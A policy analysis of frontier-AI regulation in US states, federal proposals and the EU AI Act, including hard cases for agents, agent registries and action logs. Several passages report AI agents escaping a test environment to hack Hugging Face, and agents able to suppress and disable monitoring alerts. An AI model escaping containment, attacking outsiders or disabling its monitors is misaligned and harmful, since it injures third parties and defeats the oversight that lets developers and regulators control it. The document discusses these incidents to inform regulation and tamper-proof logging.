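The yearly audit is the strongest company-level duty in any of these laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The developer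 then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company has done what the act and its own framework require, but nobody checks whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass the audit every year even if its framework promised a pause only after its model had helped someone build a weapon.

### Federal proposals and the state laws they would displace

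Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, and the proposals for one differ most in whether they include company-level regulation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most complete company-level design. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

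The two tests currently give nearly the same result, because a single run of 10^26 operations would normally cost more than $100 million. Like the cost test in SB 1047, the spending test would begin to matter only if computing became much cheaper.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million revenue, with affiliates |
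| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million a year on training |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on covered research |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put any system above the threshold through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. It appears to leave state laws in place, and there is no sign that it has left committee.

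ARI would impose wider duties. Federal officials would set minimum standards for every framework, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer. The examiners would judge both whether a framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, which would fill the gap in Illinois's approach. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how much of their own AI research they had automated, and within four business days if that changed materially.

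The blueprint would displace little state law. Complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state one only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A federal framework would probably satisfy California's framework duty, and federal examinations might satisfy Illinois's audit requirement. New York's requirement for ownership statements has no counterpart in the blueprint, so it would remain in force, as would every state law on hiring or credit decisions. The federal regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

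California and New York can let developers meet their state duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would extend this option to the rest of its act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

Earlier attempts at preemption (federal law overriding state law) were much broader and offered little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn some members tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive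 order cannot repeal a state statute, so the frontier acts stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

The federal government has meanwhile acted on individual models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and objects that nobody has specified the criteria. It also says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation, and that the Senate Commerce Committee intended to consider frontier bills within weeks. No bill appears to have become law by early December.

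### Firms that strain the company test

The triggers give different results for four hypothetical firms. The first uses 2.3 × 10^24 operations and a few million dollars to distil a model that can help someone make a nerve agent. The second is a laboratory with rich investors, $50 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in annual research spending, which trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The third is a foreign company with $2 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending, which trains a model with the same number of operations and publishes the weights. The fourth is an oil company that spends $600 million a year on general-purpose models, including $200 million on training, and has one mediocre model trained with just over 10^26 operations.

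| Firm | State acts, heavier duties | ARI blueprint | $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with a dangerous distilled model | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with little revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign developer of open weights | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper |
| Oil company with a mediocre model | Yes | Yes | No |

The most serious omission in company-based regulation is small firms. The findings in California's act state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for such models. They think a separate company-based law might work if only a few firms behind the frontier could build them, but doubt that the number would stay small. They warn that restricting who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal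 liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They put more trust in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. Their best reply is that the leading developers would still need separate supervision, which is true but does not address the nerve agent example.

The states' revenue tests can miss a developer that does dangerous work for years before it sells much. Under all three acts, the laboratory with little revenue would need no safety framework and would face no fine for neglecting its reports. A test based on spending would avoid this gap.

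Enforcing these laws against a foreign developer is difficult. New York's act applies to models that operate even partly in the state, so it covers a foreign model that a New York company runs on its own servers. But if the developer has no office or assets in the state, it can ignore a fine. The act's penalty for operating without a filed statement applies to "any person", so the state might try to fine the local company, although the duty to file belongs to the developer. California and Illinois would have no better means of making the developer pay.

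Covering the oil company imposes compliance costs and achieves little. The EU would let the company argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but none of the three states has a comparable provision. The usual reply is that compliance is cheap for a harmless model, since a company with few dangers to assess can write a short framework. That argument holds for California but is weaker for Illinois, where the company must also pay for an audit every year.

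Companies can also try to avoid the thresholds by dividing their business among affiliates. Moving sales to a sister company doesn't reduce the revenue that counts, because all three states add up the revenue of affiliates. The computing threshold is easier to avoid. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", and neither subsidiary used enough. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group acting in concert, which would probably cover the pair. California's act has no such definition, so the state would have to persuade a court to treat the two subsidiaries as one.

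Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to do that, and they are probably right about a sham. A genuine spin-off is a harder case. If a large company sold its laboratory to independent investors, the parent's revenue would stop counting, and the laboratory would have only the lighter duties until its own revenue passed $500 million. New York's ownership statements would not reveal much, because only companies that already count as large have to file them.

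### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in the act's first eleven months. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The company, which wrote the framework and may revise it, read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods.

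A much larger case followed in November, when California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed warning signs for weeks, and had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

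Most of these allegations concern how OpenAI ran its business, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view of where the danger lies. But the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are not specific to AI and have no compute or revenue threshold. It names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, and the state does not have to show which of them trained a model under those laws.

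SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A critical safety incident under the act usually involves death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the agents did this, but OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met nearly every part of the definition. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary should at least show whether developers have reported any.

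## General-purpose agents tested against each unit

The laws on hiring tools and credit scores were developed when an AI product usually did one job that its seller could name. A general-purpose agent can do many jobs, and its seller may never learn which ones it is used for.

The user gives an agent its purpose at run time, and the agent's plan can add more. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites a test for advanced agents proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which the agent must make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. An agent that passed might commission market research, sign supply contracts, set prices and hire staff. Recruitment is on the EU's high-risk list, but neither the agent's seller nor its user would have mentioned it.

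Agents also act over many steps, which a person who checks only the result does not see. Suppose the loan agent takes 200 steps on each application, such as opening a file or querying an employer, and follows the bank's instructions on 99.9% of steps. If its lapses are independent, it will break an instruction at least once in about 18% of applications, and the loan officer may still see a sensible recommendation in every one of those applications.

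An agent's parts often come from several firms, and they can change from one task to the next. The loan agent already combines one company's model with another's instructions. If it could also call other agents, it might use one vendor's document reader on Monday and another's on Tuesday, without anyone at the bank choosing either.

### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* holds that the act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes it an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The bans on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design. Agents that deal with people or generate content have been subject to transparency rules since August 2026, and agents with a listed high-risk purpose will have to meet the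 requirements for high-risk systems. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

The Commission calls these views preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. In November 2026 the act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

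The Commission is probably right about the definitions, since it is hard to imagine an agent that is neither a model nor a system. The high-risk rules pose a harder problem because they also assume an identifiable provider, a purpose known before the sale, and a system that afterwards behaves roughly as it did in the provider's assessment.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concentrates on the last of these assumptions and concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the act's essential requirements. Suppose a hiring agent records in its notes that a manager turned down three graduates of one college. After 500 applications, it ranks that college's graduates lower. Nobody has retrained the model or edited the instructions, but the agent no longer behaves as it did when the provider tested it. The provider would have to decide whether this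 is an adaptation it had planned for or a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

This is a strong objection to some designs, but others can avoid it. A provider could save a copy of the agent's notes every day, test the agent with each copy, and delete any note that changed its rankings. That would make the drift traceable, but the agent would lose some of the learning that makes it useful.

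Four hard cases show where the other two assumptions fail. The table assumes that all the laws already passed are in force.

| Case | Model rules | System rules | Deployment rules | Decision rules | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord ranks tenants with a general assistant | Nothing about tenants | EU: the seller or the landlord, if the ranking concerns ability to pay | EU: the landlord, on the same condition | EU and perhaps Colorado: the landlord | None |
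| Three vendors' agents share a hiring process | Nothing about hiring | EU: probably the employer | EU: the employer | EU and perhaps Colorado: the employer | None |
| Many small models act together | EU: light duties for each developer | None, unless the use is on the EU list | None, unless the use is on the EU list | None, unless they decide about a person | None |
| Agents cause harm during internal testing | EU: disputed | None | None | None | Three US states: large developers |

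### A landlord and a general assistant

A landlord with 12 flats receives 30 applications for one of them. The landlord asks a general-purpose assistant to rank the applicants from their payslips and references, although the assistant's terms forbid tenant screening. The landlord offers the flat to the top-ranked applicant, and the assistant emails rejections to the other 29.

Whether the EU's high-risk rules apply depends on the wording of the request. Annex III does not list choosing private tenants, but it does list assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's draft guidelines define this as assessing someone's ability and willingness to pay, and treat housing as an essential service, so a system meant to score applicants on that basis for access to housing is high-risk. The list therefore covers a landlord asking who is most likely to pay the rent, but probably not one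 asking who would make the best neighbour, although that question leaves much more room for prejudice.

If a use is on the high-risk list, someone has to take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the view that the user of a general assistant defines its purpose and may therefore take on those duties. But it warns that many sellers may fail the draft guidelines' test, which requires them to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently, because they advertise their assistants for recruitment or legal research. A seller whose website suggested the assistant for "property management" would probably remain responsible, regardless of its terms.

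If the seller's exclusion is clear and consistent, the landlord becomes the provider by typing one question. The landlord would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and an entry in the EU database before using a ranking that takes a minute to produce. As a deployer judging creditworthiness, the landlord would also have to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Few landlords with 12 flats will do any of this, and an authority would seldom find out. Someone letting a spare room might not count as a deployer, because the act excludes personal, non-professional use.

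The seller is the only party that could easily prevent the ranking, because requests pass through its servers and it could program the assistant to refuse them. But once the seller has properly excluded the use, the high-risk rules do not require it to enforce the exclusion. A possible remedy is in the Digital Omnibus's ban on sexual images made without consent, which makes a seller liable for foreseeable results if it lacks reasonable safeguards. Under a similar test for tenant ranking, a seller could not rely on a ban in its terms of service alone. The test would also lead assistants to refuse some harmless requests, such as a tenant's question about how a landlord might rate an application.

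Decision rules fit this case best because they do not depend on what the seller intended. If the landlord simply followed the ranking, each of the 29 refusals was probably a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and each applicant could contest it. In Colorado the landlord would owe them explanations, unless the exclusion for general chatbots applied. American fair-housing law forbids discrimination against tenants whatever tool the landlord uses. These protections are weak in practice because an applicant who receives a polite email has no reason to suspect that a machine was involved.

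### Three hiring agents from three vendors

An employer hiring delivery drivers for the holiday season has 1,000 applicants. It connects agents from three vendors to process the applications. The first agent copies each application into a standard record, the second returns any incomplete record to the applicant, and the third offers an interview to everyone whose record is complete within 24 hours.

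Suppose 200 of the applicants have foreign driving licences. The first agent fails to recognise 25% of these and 2% of domestic licences, so it leaves the licence field blank for 50 foreign-licence holders and 16 others. The second agent correctly returns those 66 records as incomplete, and the third correctly closes its bookings before the applicants reply. The results are very unequal:

| Applicants | Number | Offered an interview | Share |
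|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign licence | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Domestic licence | 800 | 784 | 98% |

The first vendor can truthfully advertise that its agent reads 93.4% of licences correctly. The other two agents made no mistakes. None of the agents scored or ranked anyone, and each did a narrow procedural task of the kind that providers can normally exempt from the high-risk rules.

The draft guidelines nevertheless cover the employer's arrangement, because the European Commission applies its rule on split products to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The first agent's records determine who gets an interview, so the employer could not argue that this agent is separable from the rest. The employer is probably both the provider and the deployer of the combined system.

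The vendors' position is less clear. One paragraph of the draft withdraws the exemption from any narrow system that is part of a complex interconnected one, "such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this makes the first vendor's document reader high-risk when a customer links it to other agents. But elsewhere the draft requires providers to classify a system before they sell it, and at that point the vendor cannot know what customers will connect to it. The Commission could fix this in the final version by repeating the condition that the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, and by stating that only the party that links the agents becomes the provider of the combination.

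It is harder to determine who linked the agents if the employer uses a general agent and tells it only to "hire 900 drivers". The agent might find the three vendors' agents in an online marketplace and replace one of them a week later. No person designed the combination, and the written agreements a provider must have with its suppliers would have to cover firms the employer has never heard of. Holding the employer responsible still makes sense, since it wanted the hiring done and can limit which agents its own agent may call. But it would be taking on a provider's duties for a system that might last a few days.

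The number of vendors matters less for the rejected drivers. No human took part in the 66 rejections, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the employer is responsible for them. An applicant told that the employer had no licence on file would know that the reason was wrong. In Colorado, the employer could argue that each tool only organised information and is therefore excluded from the act. The state could reasonably reply that together the tools screened out applicants before any person saw them.

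Individual rights would not reveal that foreign licences caused most of the rejections. The employer could find that out in an afternoon by comparing the two groups. In the EU, the employer would also have to monitor the combined system once that system counted as high-risk. A vendor testing its own agent could not have found the problem unless it knew what happened to a blank field.

### Many small models acting together

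Suppose a firm that tests its clients' network security downloads five open-weight models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. One plans, one reads code, one writes programs that exploit flaws, one operates tools, and one checks the results. The firm runs 80 copies of each, and the 400 agents share notes. None of the models could break into a well-defended network alone, but the group can.

The five models together took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the EU's upper threshold. The EU counts them separately, like the three specialised models joined by a router in the earlier example, so their developers have only the lighter duties. The Commission can also designate a model for its autonomy or use of tools, but this power helps little here because each model is unremarkable alone and its developer does not know about the other four.

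Counting the compute the agents use while running would not bring them near the existing thresholds. If each model has 40 billion active parameters and each agent processes 5 million tokens a day, the group uses about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP a day and would take more than 170 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Testing every combination in advance is also impractical. A user could form 1,225 pairs and more than 2.1 million groups of five from 50 open models, and could also vary the instructions and the number of copies. A developer can test its model with a few likely partner models, ideally starting with the strongest available, but many of the partners may not exist yet.

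The assembled group of agents is an AI system, and the firm is its provider. The EU's high-risk rules still probably do not apply, because testing a client's network does not seem to be on the list of high-risk uses. Rules that regulate companies do not apply either, because the firm trained no model, has modest revenue and spends almost nothing on research. If the agents broke into a network without permission, general law on computer crime and negligence would apply to the firm afterwards.

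Adding offensive security tools to the EU's list would cover honest firms, which state their purpose openly, but criminals would ignore the requirement. A rule on the assembled system's abilities would address the danger more directly, since the firm can test the group of agents it has built. But the law would have to define which groups need testing, and a firm that never tested its agents could claim not to know what they could do together.

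### Harm during internal testing

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case of this kind. OpenAI's agents worked together for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California's lawsuit seeks a court order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

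Rules on systems, deployments and decisions do not cover a case like this, because the developer had not sold the agents, the agents had no listed purpose, and they were not making decisions about anyone. Model rules cover it only if they apply before release, which is disputed in the EU. The Commission is looking into agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the act covers models that escape a test environment.

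The doubt comes from the act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company whose agents escaped would say it never meant to test them in those conditions.

The Commission has two possible replies. First, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable pre-release model, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to assess its risks and report serious incidents. The same duties may apply to the other model if OpenAI made it by training Sol further, because the Commission treats a developer's own later versions as the same model. Second, the act requires developers to notify the Commission of a model before they have finished training it, which suggests that legislators did not mean to exempt everything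 before release. Neither argument would work against a laboratory that trained a new model from scratch, kept it below the threshold and never sold it.

Uuk reports that the Commission has so far asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. In an open letter, three civil-society groups urge EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

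Self-declaration is weakest during internal testing, because the developer may not know what has happened. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would not have required OpenAI to tell the authorities anything before then.

Only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are designed for this situation, because they require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. But their thresholds exclude smaller laboratories and they define incidents narrowly, so officials have relied on older law. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, City & State Pennsylvania reports. Consumer-protection law fits poorly when the victim was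 not a customer, which may explain why California also pleaded public nuisance, a doctrine that does not require a sale. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, Boone reports. If so, that supports a rule that covers all of them before an attack.

### Registering agents

In three of the four cases, an outsider would struggle to tell which agents were involved and who was responsible for them. Hadfield proposes registering the agents themselves. States already require companies to register a name and an address where a court can send legal papers, so that people can sue a company without tracing its shareholders. An agent that signs contracts with strangers over several days would need a similar public and lasting identity.

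Under the simpler version of Hadfield's proposal, each registration names a person or business that answers for what the agent does. Legislators would still have to decide whether that is the user or the developer of the underlying model. Under a more ambitious version, the agent would itself be a legal person that could own property, sue and be sued, as a company can. Hadfield notes that such an agent would also need assets or insurance, because a judgment against an agent with no money would not compensate anyone.

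Anyone doing business with an agent would have a legal duty to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker may lawfully work, so the registry would not rely mainly on inspectors. If an agent broke the rules, the registry could revoke its registration, and other firms would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch. The registry could also cover foreign agents, which would need to register to trade in the country.

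A registry has to define what counts as one agent, which again means choosing a unit. If each running copy counts as an agent, the security firm, whose 400 copies restart every ten minutes, would make 57,600 registrations a day. If the registry lists the operator and the agent's general design instead, the firm needs only one entry, but it will not show which copy did the damage. A workable compromise would be to register the operator once and have it number each copy.

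Avoiding registration would often be easy. An agent that uses a website through its owner's browser and password looks like the owner, so the website's operator has no reason to ask for a registration. Checks by counterparties also depend on the agent dealing with them openly. According to Boone, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

The landlord's assistant would pass the check, because registration shows who operates an agent, not what the landlord asked it to do. An agent registry also would not cover internal testing unless legislators extended it to agents that are not supposed to interact with outsiders.

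Hadfield also supports a separate registry for the most advanced models, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, to mark where governments stop understanding the technology rather than where danger begins. The registry would cover models that a developer wants to deploy in the country. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and uses it only internally should have to check that the model is registered.

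### Identifiers and action logs

An identifier is a number or digital signature that an agent attaches to its messages and tool calls. If the three hiring agents used identifiers, an investigator could trace the blank licence field to the first vendor's agent without relying on what the vendors said about each other. Private identity schemes exist or are in development, but Hadfield points out that they bind only their members, so an outsider harmed by an agent would need a public scheme.

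An action log goes further by recording what the agent did at each step. The EU's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not cover the security firm's agents.

Lawmakers could instead make the action the unit, so that duties start when an agent does a particular thing, whatever its seller intended. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a step in this direction by mapping actions to the legislation each one triggers. For example, reading a payslip triggers data protection law, emailing an applicant triggers the transparency rules, and scoring the applicant's ability to pay triggers the high-risk rules. The same approach would suit Suleyman's retail agent, whose seller could not have listed its tasks in advance.

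Action rules cannot replace assessment before sale, since they apply only once the agent acts. A provider could prepare by requiring a person to approve certain actions first, such as payments above a limit or commands on another company's computers. Action rules would still miss harm that builds up from steps that are harmless on their own. In the drivers' case, no single action by the three agents would have triggered a rule on discrimination.

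| Measure | What a regulator could see | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Who answers for an agent | Run the agent under a person's own account, or break in |
| Model registry | What the most advanced models can do, as their developers describe it | Use smaller models, or keep a model internal |
| Agent identifiers | Which agent did which step | Remove the identifier, or use agents that carry none |
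| Action logs | What an agent did, and in what order | Delete or alter the log, or act outside the logged tools |

A log is only good evidence if the agent cannot change it. According to Boone, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The obvious precaution is to store logs on a separate system where agents can add entries but not change or delete them. Logs kept by the firms that receive the agents' requests are also harder for an operator to falsify, and an investigator can compare them with the operator's own.

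The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. For METR's own inquiry into the July attack, three investigators, one from the safety research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact the published report, although METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. A regulator with its own right to the logs would not need the company's cooperation.

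The logs would also take a long time to read. If each of the 1,000 driver applications took 200 steps, the log would contain 200,000 entries, and an inspector who spent five seconds on each would need about 278 hours. Starting from one rejected driver's complaint, an inspector could find the blank licence field in that driver's record in a few minutes, then ask for every other record with the same gap.
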